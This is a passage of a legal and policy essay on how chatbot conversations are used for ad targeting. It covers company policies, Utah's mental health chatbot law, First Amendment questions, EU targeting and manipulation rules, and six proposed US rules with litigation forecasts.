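Meta's users cannot fully opt out of having their chatbot conversations used to personalize advertisements, according to *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025). A ChatGPT user who turns off personalization still sees advertisements based on the current chat. ChatGPT also has a free version without advertisements, which allows fewer messages and lacks some tools, such as image generation, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. In the European Union, OpenAI's privacy policy requires the user's consent for personalized advertising, according to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026).

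Meta and OpenAI exclude sensitive subjects in different ways. Meta's promise limits which conversations may influence an advertisement, but it does not cover the posts and videos that Meta recommends. OpenAI's promise limits where an advertisement may appear. Its help page does not explain whether a conversation about grief could influence an advertisement shown later beside a conversation about travel. To keep its promise, OpenAI needs software that recognizes grief, and a less careful company could use the same software to decide when to sell.

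Companies set these policies and can change them. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, bar advertisements for gambling, alcohol and political causes, but the company expects to allow more categories as its safeguards mature. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceiving consumers if it breaks a published promise, but it is much harder to pursue a company that changes the promise first.

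### What a conversation reveals

A prescribing record showed what a doctor had prescribed, but the detailer had to guess why. The man with the small kitchen told the chatbot his budget, his reason for waiting and his wife's objection before he bought anything. OpenAI tells advertisers that people share "richer context" in ChatGPT. A conversation can also reveal fear, loneliness or doubt that someone might not mention to a salesperson. It can include facts about people who never consented to share them, such as the man's wife.

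Companies can also draw wrong conclusions from conversations. People ask questions for a friend, a school essay or a novel, and a woman researching bankruptcy law may be a student rather than a debtor. A prescription record at least shows a decision that someone made. A company that treats every question as a fact about the person asking will get some profiles wrong, and badly matched messages can persuade less than generic ones.

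One chatbot could do the work of the pharmacy, the data company and the detailer. It could draw out the man's objections by asking helpful questions and then answer them on a seller's behalf. A doctor could refuse to see detailers and still practice medicine, but the man cannot avoid the sales pitch without giving up the assistant he uses for other things. Salvi and colleagues point out that major companies had earlier called advertising in chats "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

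OpenAI's advertising system is currently separate from the model that writes answers, and the model cannot see the advertisements unless a user shares one by choosing "Ask ChatGPT". Users may find this separation harder to notice if they can get advice from ChatGPT and talk to an advertiser in the same window. OpenAI was working with Smartly, an advertising technology company, on advertisements that users can talk to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is hiring ad-tech firms to make ChatGPT ads talk back* (2026). OpenAI says that a user who messages an advertiser through an advertisement reveals only those messages.

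### Utah's limits on mental health chatbots

Utah has gone further than company policy for mental health chatbots. Its legislature enacted HB 452 in March 2025, and the law took effect on May 7. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, an earlier agreement between the state's AI office and a company offering a mental health chatbot for students helped shape the law. HB 452 covers chatbots that hold therapist-like conversations and that the supplier presents, or a reasonable person would see, as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition.

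Suppose a woman in Utah tells such a chatbot that she has barely slept since her mother died and drinks wine to get through the evening. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) restricts what the supplier may do with her messages:

1. The supplier may not sell her messages or identifiable health information to a third party, or share them, with a few exceptions for health information.
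2. The chatbot may not advertise a specific product during the conversation unless it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsor.
3. The supplier may not use her messages to decide whether to show her an advertisement, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself.
4. It may not use them to decide which product to advertise to her.
5. It may not use them to customize how an advertisement looks or sounds.

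Each violation carries a fine of up to $2,500. An advertising service would need at least 500 clicks to earn that much at the bids OpenAI recommends. Suppliers that adopt detailed compliance policies may have a defense, according to ETO AGORA's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025). No court appears to have ruled on whether the law is constitutional.

The ban on sale and sharing has the best chance of surviving a challenge under *Sorrell*. Unlike Vermont's law, it bars researchers and journalists, as well as marketers, from getting the records. Its exceptions let health information go to a health care provider with the user's consent, to the user's health plan at the user's request, and to a contractor that the chatbot needs to work. That contractor must follow the federal medical privacy rules, which Justice Kennedy contrasted with Vermont's law.

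A supplier could reply that Utah's ban is too broad. The exceptions apply only to health information, so as written the supplier could not pass on a user's question about bus times even if she asked it to. Utah could answer that nobody can reliably separate the sensitive messages from the rest in a conversation resembling therapy. That is a reasonable argument for protecting messages she wants to keep private, but a weak one for blocking messages she wants to share.

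The labeling rule should be easier to defend. It requires a seller to state a plain fact, that someone has paid for a message, so courts would probably apply the lenient *Zauderer* test. The rule may do little good, since labels barely reduced sales in the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, but *Zauderer* requires little proof that a disclosure works.

The three limits on using her messages are closest to the part of Vermont's law that stopped drug companies from using records they already held. Utah needs them because a ban on sharing does not restrict a company that runs both the chatbot and the advertising business. But they are also the part of Utah's law most open to challenge. The supplier may use her messages to answer her, improve its software or train its next model, but not to advertise, which makes the limits content-based under *Sorrell*. They would also block a truthful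 advertisement for a bereavement group, and the law gives her no way to consent. Some grieving people would surely welcome a useful offer, as some of Vermont's doctors welcomed drug sales representatives.

Utah's answer is better than Vermont's was. The limits cover nearly every product and seller, so they do not weaken one side of a debate, and the chapter contains no finding that sellers' aims conflict with the state's. The woman's position is also closer to that of Ohralik's clients than to a trained doctor's. Most usefully, Utah can point to a harm that can occur even if the advertisement does not persuade her. People who expect a chatbot to use what they confide to sell them things may leave out details like the wine. Vermont's similar argument about patients' trust failed partly for lack of evidence.

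Utah could test its claim with an inexpensive experiment. Researchers could tell a random half of a chatbot's users that their messages may influence advertisements, tell the other half that their messages will not, and compare what the two groups disclose. Without such evidence, the state would have to ask a court to rely on common sense, which the D.C. Circuit did in a case about telephone records but the Tenth Circuit did not.

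The exception for the chatbot's own advertisements is the hardest part to defend. The supplier may use the woman's messages about her grief to decide when to offer her its premium subscription, although a grieving person is probably most vulnerable to pressure from the service she already confides in. Utah could argue that the offer concerns a service she has chosen and that her messages never leave it. A court might still infer from the exception that privacy was not the real purpose. The exception appears only in the first of the three limits, so a supplier may apparently use her messages to decide whether to promote itself but not to tailor the promotion. The law's severability clause would let a court strike down the first limit and keep the other two.

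It is unclear which chatbots Utah's law covers. Many people discuss their troubles with ChatGPT or Meta AI, and a reasonable person might believe that either can help manage anxiety. OpenAI and Meta could reply that they do not offer therapy and that the law is aimed at products that do. If a court agreed, the law would protect what a user told a therapy app but not the same words typed into a general assistant.

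### Bills in Congress and the states

State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Two proposals in Congress would affect data from conversations, including one from June 2026 that would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*, 2026). A ban on sales would not affect much of the current advertising business, because OpenAI already promises not to sell users' data and earns its advertising revenue by choosing the ads itself.

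In July Representative Becca Balint, a Vermont Democrat, introduced the Addictive Design Act, which would penalize companies that let minors use chatbots with addictive features. IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the bill lists storing and using personal information from earlier conversations among those features, along with avatars and typing bubbles. The bill would therefore remove one source of data for advertising, although it does not mention advertising. It will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

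### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

All of this assumes that the messages are speech. That assumption is safe for a labeled advertisement, because a company wrote or approved it, but less certain for a model's replies to questions.

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with invented characters on Character.AI, and she sued the company that makes it. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, though she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

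Scholars disagree less than that ruling might suggest. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) argues that current doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms, and regrets the result. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create but gives the model no rights of its own. On their view, a user who asks for a poem is speaking through a tool. This reasoning fits the dishwasher advice less well, because the man did not write it and no one at the company read it.

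The company might claim the advice as its own speech, since it trained the model and set rules for its answers. But in a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether handing decisions to AI might weaken the link between a platform's choices and any human's expression. A company that trains its assistant to favor certain values has a stronger claim than one that trains it only to please users, for the same reason that an editorial goal might protect a feed.

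A court can avoid much of this problem by starting with the listener's rights. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy*, the buyers won even though no pharmacist joined their suit. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that held back communist propaganda mailed from abroad unless the addressee asked for it, and it relied on the addressee's rights, not the foreign sender's. The man's interest in learning about countertop dishwashers is the same whether a person or a program tells him.

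According to Mei, the Court has moved since the 1970s from protecting the circulation of information toward protecting the speaker's editorial control. That trend would favor newspapers and platforms over chatbots, whose editor is hard to identify. AI companies may therefore prefer the older, listener-centered cases.

Listeners' rights can also support a limit on targeting. The person who receives the message also disclosed the information that shaped it, and she may want the answer without having her data used. A rule that lets her choose serves her interests in both information and privacy. Utah's rule does not give her that choice. Under a listener-centered approach, a Utah user who wanted personalized offers might have a stronger claim against the rule than the company would, but adding an opt-in would remove most of that claim.

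### Advertisements, recommendations and political advice

Suppose the man sees three messages about his kitchen and his city. The first is a labeled dishwasher advertisement below the answer. Because it proposes a sale, courts would normally apply the *Central Hudson* test to a limit on using his chat to select it.

The second is a sentence in the answer that recommends the same dishwasher. If the manufacturer paid for that sentence and nobody told him, a state could call it misleading and ban it at the first step of the test. Hidden promotion is easy to miss, as the book-shopping experiment showed. If nobody paid, the sentence resembles a product review, and a court that considered it speech might protect it fully. A recommendation of the chatbot company's own products falls between these two cases, because the company has an economic motive even without a sponsor.

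Utah's law regulates advertising but allows a mental health chatbot to recommend a licensed professional, even a specific one. Read literally, that exemption could cover a therapist who pays for referrals, and the chatbot would not have to disclose the payment under that section of the law.

For the third message, the man asks which candidate for city council would do the most for renters, and the chatbot draws on his earlier complaint about rent. The answer sells nothing, so *Central Hudson* does not apply. If the answer is protected speech, a law against using his past messages to shape it would face strict scrutiny. The state would do better to require disclosure when a campaign has paid for the answer, since the Supreme Court has upheld rules requiring political advertisements to identify their sponsors. OpenAI may refuse political advertisements and Meta may ignore political chats when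 it chooses advertisements, because neither is a government. A state that ordered every chatbot company to do the same would be restricting campaigns' speech.

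## The European Union's limits on targeting

The European Union has restricted the use of personal data in online political advertising since October 2025. The restrictions had to be proportionate but did not have to satisfy strict scrutiny, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both personal data and free expression and ranks neither above the other. EU rules now cover most of the steps between recording someone's behavior and showing them a message meant to persuade them.

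| Rule | What it limits | Whom it binds | Largest fine, as a share of worldwide revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (2018) | Collecting, sharing, analyzing and using personal data | Nearly every organization | 4% |
| Digital Services Act (2024) | Choosing an audience with sensitive data or a minor's data | Online platforms | 6% |
| Political advertising regulation (2025) | Targeting and delivering online political advertisements with personal data | Whoever controls the data | 4% |
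| AI Act bans (2025) | Manipulative techniques and exploiting vulnerability | Companies that sell or use AI systems | 7% |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed 2026) | The Digital Services Act's targeting bans, beyond platforms; manipulative interfaces | Businesses that deal with consumers | 6% |

### A legal basis for every use

Suppose a man in Lyon buys antacids with a loyalty card. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids anyone to use his personal data without one of six legal bases. Advertisers usually rely on three: he consented, they need the data to perform a contract with him, or they have a legitimate interest that his own interests do not outweigh. The supermarket needs a legal basis to record his purchases and to sell the data. The data company that buys it needs one to build his profile, and the antacid maker needs one to use the profile. If the profile shows that he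 probably has chronic heartburn, it contains health data, which a company generally cannot use for advertising without his explicit consent.

People can object to a company's use of their data. When the company relies on a legitimate interest, it may continue for most purposes if it shows compelling reasons. But when the purpose is direct marketing, people need not give a reason for objecting, and the company must stop both the marketing and any profiling connected with it.

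Tanya O'Carroll, a British campaigner, sued Meta to enforce her right to object to direct marketing, an EU rule that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Facebook had shown her advertisements about babies soon after she learned she was pregnant, before she had told people in her private life. Meta argued that its advertisements were not direct marketing because advertisers could reach only groups of at least 100 people. In March 2025 it settled the lawsuit by agreeing to stop using her data to target advertisements at her, so no court ruled on that argument.

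The right to object singles out marketing, as Vermont's law did, and does not restrict researchers or journalists. Like Maine's law, it lets companies keep using a person's data until that person refuses. An American court applying *Sorrell* would still ask why only marketers have to stop, but European courts do not begin with that question.

The requirement for a legal basis has led Meta to change how it justifies personalized advertising, but slowly. In 2018 Meta told users that personalized advertisements were part of the service they had signed up for, so it needed their data to perform the contract. Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises Meta because its European headquarters are in Dublin, fined it €390 million in January 2023 for relying on that argument. Meta then claimed a legitimate interest in advertising.

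The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, weakened both arguments in July 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* quotes the ruling as allowing a company to rely on a contract only if using the data is "objectively indispensable" to what it promised the user. The law firm Matheson reports that the Court also rejected funding a social network through personalized advertising as a legitimate interest that could justify such extensive use of data. The remaining basis was consent, which the Court held that users can validly give even to a dominant company, but the company has to prove that they gave it freely.

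Meta next asked Europeans to accept targeted advertising or pay a monthly fee, an offer that privacy regulators rejected, according to Fortune (2024). In April 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined Meta €200 million for the same offer under the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest platforms. That December Meta promised a free version that would use less personal data for advertising, starting in January 2026, more than seven years after the GDPR began to apply.

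Consent does not permit every use of personal data. In October 2024, Eunews reports, the Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems that a social network may not use personal data for targeted advertising without limits on the data's age or type. A company that wanted to build an advertising profile from years of chatbot conversations would face the same objection.

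### Prescription data in England

England had its own dispute about selling prescribing records. The Independent reported that Source Informatics, part of the same group as Vermont's opponent, IMS Health, wanted to build a database to help drug companies target family doctors more precisely. It gave pharmacists software that copied their prescription records without anything that identified a patient. The records kept the doctors' names, according to Swan Turton's *Anonymised medical data not protected by law of confidence*. Pharmacists would receive £150 a year, and a charity would receive £15 for each doctor who agreed to take part.

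The Department of Health advised that the scheme breached patients' confidence, and a High Court judge agreed. On December 21, 1999, the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. According to CMS Law-Now's *Identical Information* (2000), the court reasoned that a patient does not own a prescription or the information on it, and can control its use only so far as needed to protect privacy. The test for breach of confidence was whether the scheme would trouble a reasonable pharmacist's conscience. The judges thought it would not, since nobody could learn who the patients were. They declined to consider whether targeted marketing harmed the public by raising the National Health Service's drug bill.

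The IMS group won in both countries, but the rulings had different effects. Vermont's loss limited what any American legislature can do, whereas the English judges were interpreting a common law duty that Parliament could change. They did not decide whether the records were speech. According to Hansard (2000), a health minister told Parliament in April 2000 that the government had no plans to legislate in this area for the moment, and said in July that she had withdrawn the request to appeal to the House of Lords, then the highest court, because she thought more litigation would not serve the public interest.

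The ruling was also narrow, since it concerned patient confidentiality and the doctors had consented. The court thought that the EU's 1995 data protection directive, the GDPR's predecessor, probably did not cover making records anonymous. SCL's *Processing Anonymous Data* reports that Britain's regulator later disagreed. The regulator's view was that removing names is itself a use of personal data, and that a pharmacist who keeps the original records may not have made the data truly anonymous.

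The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007), written by the EU's national data protection authorities, uses prescribing records as its first example. A record of what an identifiable doctor prescribes can be personal data about the doctor even if the patient is anonymous, and giving it to a drug company discloses personal data to a third party. Under the GDPR, the drug company therefore needs a legal basis, and the doctor can make it stop using the records for marketing. European nurses who prescribe have the same right. The AMA's opt-out covers only physicians and lets drug companies keep the records.

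### Audiences that platforms may not choose

The Digital Services Act adds two bans that consent cannot lift. An online platform may not show advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. It also may not show advertisements based on profiling to someone it knows with reasonable certainty is a minor. The second ban resembles the ones that Texas and Louisiana lost in court, and it applies even if a parent consents. The diet tea company could still advertise beside a dieting video, because choosing an advertisement based on the video does not require a profile of the girl watching it.

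In June 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target users by their LinkedIn groups, after campaigners complained that membership could reveal sensitive facts and the Commission asked about it. LinkedIn was not fined. The first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, partly concerned X's public archive of advertisements, not its targeting.

The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed that recommends posts without profiling, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Users keep the personalized feed unless they switch, whereas California's law removes it from children unless a parent consents. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the unprofiled feed easy to choose on Facebook and Instagram and to stop overriding the user's choice. Bits of Freedom, the digital rights group that sued, had complained that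 the apps kept switching users back to the personalized feed.

### Political advertising

Suppose a candidate for city council in Lyon wants to reach renters online. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) lets her use personal data for this only if three conditions hold:

1. Whoever controls the data collected them from the voters themselves. She cannot use a list bought from a data company that compiled it from other sources.
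2. Each voter has explicitly consented to the use of the data for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. The targeting does not involve profiling with sensitive data, such as political opinions or union membership.

A political advertiser may not target anyone it knows to be at least a year below voting age. A voter who refuses consent must be able to use an equivalent service without political advertisements. Parties can still send newsletters to their members and subscribers, as long as they do not use personal data to choose who gets which message.

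Anyone who targets an advertisement must explain the targeting logic to the recipient, including the groups targeted, the kinds of data used and whether an AI system chose the audience. These rules apply only to advertising. A chatbot's answer about which candidate would help renters would be a political advertisement if a campaign paid for it, but otherwise would not clearly count as one.

Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Google announced its decision in November 2024, arguing that the law defined political advertising too broadly for it to identify such advertisements reliably. Meta followed in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty. The definition is broad, covering any message, not just a party's, that is "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a legislative process. *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, an encyclopedia article, cites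 warnings that this could discourage paid messages about abortion or domestic violence when a bill on the subject is pending. The Commission published its guidelines only two days before the rules took effect, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*.

The most serious drawback of the European approach is that the two companies also stopped selling advertisements that use no personal data, such as one beside a newspaper article about rents, even though the regulation allows them. This probably hurts new candidates and small charities most, because they do not have large followings to post to. Supporters of the regulation can fairly answer that the companies chose to stop and had the money to comply.

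American judges have treated the same reaction as evidence against a law. In 2018 Maryland required online publishers to disclose who had bought political advertisements, and Google stopped selling them in the state. The Fourth Circuit ruled for a group of newspapers in 2019 and cited Google's withdrawal as a sign that the law chilled speech. The EU's much heavier rules seem unlikely to survive that reasoning.

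### Manipulation and significant harm

The AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, deals with the persuasion itself. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Each ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort a person's behavior in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines have been possible since August 2025.

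The AI Act leaves open much of the dispute over what manipulation is, but its requirement of significant harm narrows the question. A casino that offers an upset woman free bets at two in the morning may well lead her to gamble when she otherwise would not. Losing a single €20 stake would hardly be significant harm, but heavy debts from months of such offers probably would be. Because the effect is enough, a regulator would not have to prove that the casino meant to harm her.

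The Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, say that personalized advertising is not inherently manipulative. Whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt count as economic situations that a system may not exploit, but loneliness generally does not, since anyone can be lonely. The woman would therefore have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques, unless the casino had also used her debts.

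The threshold has one clear advantage over Vermont's law, which is that it names a harm other than successful persuasion. "Significant harm" is still a loose phrase, and a company might object to it much as NetChoice objected to "materially detrimental". European regulators can answer that complaint with long guidelines, though these do not bind courts.

### Weighing expression against data protection

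Under the GDPR, data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against others, including freedom of expression. The regulation requires EU countries to write exemptions for journalism, academic work, art and literature, so it openly favors some speakers over others. In *Sorrell*, the fact that journalists and researchers could use records closed to marketers counted against Vermont. In Europe, such exemptions count in the law's favor, as evidence that legislators protected the speech they thought mattered most.

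The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and hears cases from 46 countries, has accepted strong limits on publishing true facts. Finland makes tax records public. A Finnish newspaper printed the income of about 1.2 million people, and a related company let customers request a person's figures by text message. When Finland stopped the bulk publication, the companies claimed this violated their freedom of expression. The court ruled against them in 2017 by 15 votes to 2 because it saw no public interest in publishing raw figures on that scale. An American publisher would have had a strong case under *Florida Star* because the records were public.

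Political speech gets more protection than commercial speech, but governments can still restrict it. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights voted 9–8 to uphold Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, which had kept an animal rights group's commercial off the air. In a commercial case in November 2025, the EU's General Court, whose rulings can be appealed, rejected Amazon's claim that the duties the Digital Services Act places on the largest platforms violated its rights, including freedom of expression. One of those duties was to offer recommendations without profiling.

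The political advertising regulation goes further, because its preamble lists targeting among the threats to free expression. A voter who sees only the message chosen for her may miss what the candidate tells others. That argument is based on the listener's interests, as the Supreme Court's was in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy*, but it reaches nearly the opposite result. Its weakness is that European legislators can act on it with little proof, and they did not have to address evidence that using personal facts makes AI only slightly more persuasive.

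### Weak enforcement and a new proposal

Critics of the European rules mostly complain that companies ignore them. The €390 million fine against Meta was about a third of one percent of its worldwide revenue in 2022. Meta received a larger fine of about $1.3 billion for sending data to the United States, not for targeting. Individuals who sue get even less from Meta than regulators do. In December 2025 Austria's Supreme Court ruled for Schrems, holding that Meta needed consent for personalized advertising and explicit consent for sensitive data. JURIST's *Austria supreme court rules Meta's personalized ads unlawful* (2025) reports that the case took eleven years, cost more than €200,000 and won him €500 in damages. He also won the right to a full copy of his data, a right that may be worth more to other claimants than the money.

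The other common complaint is consent fatigue. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, warned that consent protects people poorly because many click "I agree" to anything a website shows them. He wanted rules that apply whatever people click, as the Digital Services Act's bans do. Transparency notices may have a similar weakness. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, when readers were told afterwards which books were promoted, those who had seen "Sponsored" labels were as likely to change their minds as those who had not, apparently because many had not taken the labels in.

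In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Websites would have to let people refuse tracking with one click and could not ask again for six months. The package would also narrow what counts as personal data, which could exempt some advertising data from the rules. According to a PYMNTS post by two competition lawyers, the Commission, the Council of national governments and the data protection authorities still disagreed about it.

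On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. Apple, Google and TikTok had told it that existing law already covered the problems, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Existing law does cover some of them, but the Digital Services Act's targeting bans apply only to platforms. The new Act would extend those bans to other businesses, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). For example, an online shop could no longer use its own profile of a girl it knows to be fourteen to choose which advertisements to show her. The Act would also ban interfaces that are likely to manipulate consumers, and personalized prices likely to harm people the seller knows to be minors or vulnerable.

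The proposal has stronger enforcement provisions than its predecessors. The Commission itself could investigate infringements that affect much of the EU, without waiting for a national authority such as Ireland's, and impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide revenue. The Commission's impact assessment estimated that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that estimate but objects that the proposal still leaves too much work to users. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("a missed opportunity"), argues that it leaves tracking and the data trade untouched. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances but question its scope and coherence.

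The proposed article on advertising leaves out a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerability, which the impact assessment's preferred option included. This is the most relevant omission for AI persuasion. The draft widens its definition of a vulnerable consumer to include someone whose judgment is impaired by a grave misfortune, which could describe a person in mourning and, less clearly, the woman offered free bets after a breakup. But the draft uses vulnerability to restrict personalized prices, and its new ban on targeted advertising would cover only profiling that uses sensitive data or profiling of known minors. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the Act would apply a year after it entered into force.

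## Six ways to write an AI targeting rule, tested against the cases

An American legislature could not simply copy the European Union's limits on targeting, because companies would challenge each of them under the First Amendment. Legislators and scholars have proposed at least six kinds of rule it could try:

1. Conversation rule: AI companies may not use what people tell a chatbot for marketing without their consent.
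2. Sale ban: no firm may sell or share behavioral data except for a few listed purposes.
3. Opt-in rule: a firm needs a person's express consent for every secondary use of their data, meaning any use beyond the one it collected the data for.
4. Distress rule: nobody may time a message to an inferred state of distress.
5. Notice rule: a message shaped by personal data must say so.
6. Loyalty duty: firms that hold behavioral data must not use it against the people it describes.

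The table gives rough forecasts of whether each rule would survive a company's challenge over commercial messages.

| Rule | Closest precedent | As written | Most useful change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation rule | *Sorrell*, *ACA Connects* | Slightly better than even | Let users refuse other secondary uses too | Likely |
| Sale ban | *Trans Union* | About even | Cover sales to customers, not publication | Likely |
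| Opt-in rule | *U.S. West*, *ACA Connects* | Slightly worse than even | Require opt-in only for sensitive records | Better than even |
| Distress rule | *Went For It* | Unlikely | Ban listed kinds of data in paid offers | About even |
| Notice rule | *National Retail Federation v. James* | About even | Cover only paid messages and state one fact | Very likely |
| Loyalty duty | *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) | Unlikely | Name the forbidden acts | About even |

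### A worked example: marketing from conversations

Suppose a state passes the conversation rule, and a company that sells advertisements in its chatbot sues. The rule resembles real bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) describes state bills that range from encryption requirements to bans on selling chat logs or using what people type for advertising. The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, would extend limits like Utah's from mental health chatbots to nearly all chatbots. It is stricter than the conversation rule because it has no exception for users who consent to advertising.

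The company would first argue that the rule singles out chatbot companies. They could not use conversations to match advertisements to people, but a search engine could still use what people type, and a supermarket could still use loyalty card data. That makes the rule speaker-based. Maine's internet providers made a similar complaint and did not win on it, and the Supreme Court accepted in *TikTok* that a government may address part of a problem. The state would still need a reason for starting with chatbots, and it has a fairly good one because people tell chatbots their reasons and worries, which purchase records do not contain.

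The rule covers only marketing, so the company could still train its next model on the conversations or sell them to a pollster. Vermont's law had the same flaw, which led Justice Kennedy to call the doctors' choice contrived. Foushee's bill mostly avoids this by also requiring consent before a company trains on an adult's conversations, barring the sale of chat logs and letting users delete them. But the bill defines an advertisement as a message that someone pays the chatbot company to display, so it appears to leave much the same gap as Utah's law when a company sells its own subscription.

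The company would then ask for strict scrutiny because the rule singles out both a subject and a group of speakers. The court would probably apply the *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, instead. Friel (2025), a lawyer for businesses, argues in *Constitutional Overreach of Privacy Impact Assessments* that many privacy laws are open to challenge, but he reports that since *Sorrell* federal courts have kept applying intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, even when a law singles out content or speakers. In *Vugo v. City of New York* (2019), the Second Circuit held that *Sorrell* had not replaced the *Central Hudson* test, and it upheld a ban on advertisements inside ride-hailing cars even though taxis could show them.

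Under that test, the small gains experiments found from tailoring would not help the state much. An experiment showing that people confide less in a chatbot when their words may influence advertisements would help far more, as it would help Utah.

The state is most likely to lose on the last step, whether a milder rule would do. ChatGPT users can already turn off personalized advertising, and Friel argues that the many state privacy laws with opt-outs suggest that an opt-out is enough. In *U.S. West* the judges thought that customers who did not respond to a request for permission might be indifferent. A state could test this by asking a random sample of users, in plain words and with two equally easy answers, whether they will allow personalized advertising. Suppose 70 out of 100 refuse, while only 5 out of 100 other users have turned the setting off. Then about 65 out of 100 users get personalized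 advertising only because nobody asked them.

The state should also define consent carefully. Under Foushee's bill, refusing cannot take more steps than agreeing, and neither silence nor acceptance of general terms counts as consent. This is a sensible model for the conversation rule, but a long consent procedure would burden the company more and so weaken the state's case.

A narrower version could let companies match advertisements to the current conversation and require consent only for using stored conversations. It would be easier to defend but would protect people less, because a single conversation can reveal a lot. The man who wanted a small dishwasher, for example, revealed his budget, his lease and his wife's objection in one chat.

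The conversation rule as written therefore has a slightly better than even chance of surviving. It would probably survive if users could also refuse to have their data used for training or sold, and if the state had run both experiments before passing it. Its chances would be lower in the Tenth Circuit, which wanted proof of further injury in *U.S. West*, than in the D.C. Circuit, which accepted common sense. A trade group that challenged the whole law would also have to build the record that *Moody* requires.

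### Limits on sale and secondary use

Among the limits on data, the sale ban has the best precedent, *Trans Union*, and it resembles the kind of privacy law that Kennedy contrasted with Vermont's. The strongest objection is that the ban covers "sharing," which includes publishing. A newspaper that reported a senator's purchases would break the ban, and courts struck down California's law on actors' ages and West Virginia's law on officials' addresses for restricting that sort of publication. The best change is to limit the ban to transfers to customers in return for payment or something else of value.

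The list of permitted purposes also matters. Filling an order, preventing fraud and obeying a court are functions that favor nobody's message. Adding "health education" or "energy-saving advice" would start to favor some messages over others, as Vermont's law did. A government could also weaken its defense of a targeting rule by forcing companies to share customer data elsewhere. New York City adopted its delivery-app data-sharing law partly to help restaurants recover from the pandemic, according to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026). A government that banned some transfers of customer data but required others in order to help a favored industry would have trouble arguing that it cared about privacy.

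With these changes the sale ban would likely survive, but it would hardly affect companies such as Meta and OpenAI, which choose advertisements using data they collect themselves.

The opt-in rule would affect those companies, since it covers a firm's use of its own records. It also treats all purposes alike, so it avoids the main fault of Vermont's law. But it is so broad that a bookshop would need every customer's permission to use last year's orders to decide how many copies to stock, and the state could hardly show that such use harms anyone.

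*U.S. West* is the worst precedent for the state, and the case over Maine's law is the best, although it ended before trial. Friel also cites a Florida trial judge who upheld a rule requiring consent for automated sales calls, because companies could still make live calls, send e-mail or write letters. The state could likewise argue that companies can still use untargeted advertising, but the Tenth Circuit rejected that argument in *U.S. West*.

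The most useful change would be to require opt-in only for records that people keep private, such as conversations, health and location, and to allow opt-out for the rest. That distinction, like those in federal laws on medical and video records, depends on the kind of record rather than the message. The change should raise the rule's chances in court to better than even.

### Timing and distress

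Florida's rule that lawyers wait thirty days before writing to accident victims is the closest precedent for the distress rule, but it is a weak one. Florida supported its rule with a survey, and the rule restricted only one profession for a month after a known event. The distress rule would apply to every sender at any time, including a counseling service that noticed someone was in trouble, and no experiment has yet isolated the effect of timing.

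The strongest objection is practical. Software trained to increase sales may learn that people who delete messages at two in the morning spend more, without labeling them as distressed. A company could truthfully say that it had not inferred distress, and a prosecutor would have to argue about what the software had learned.

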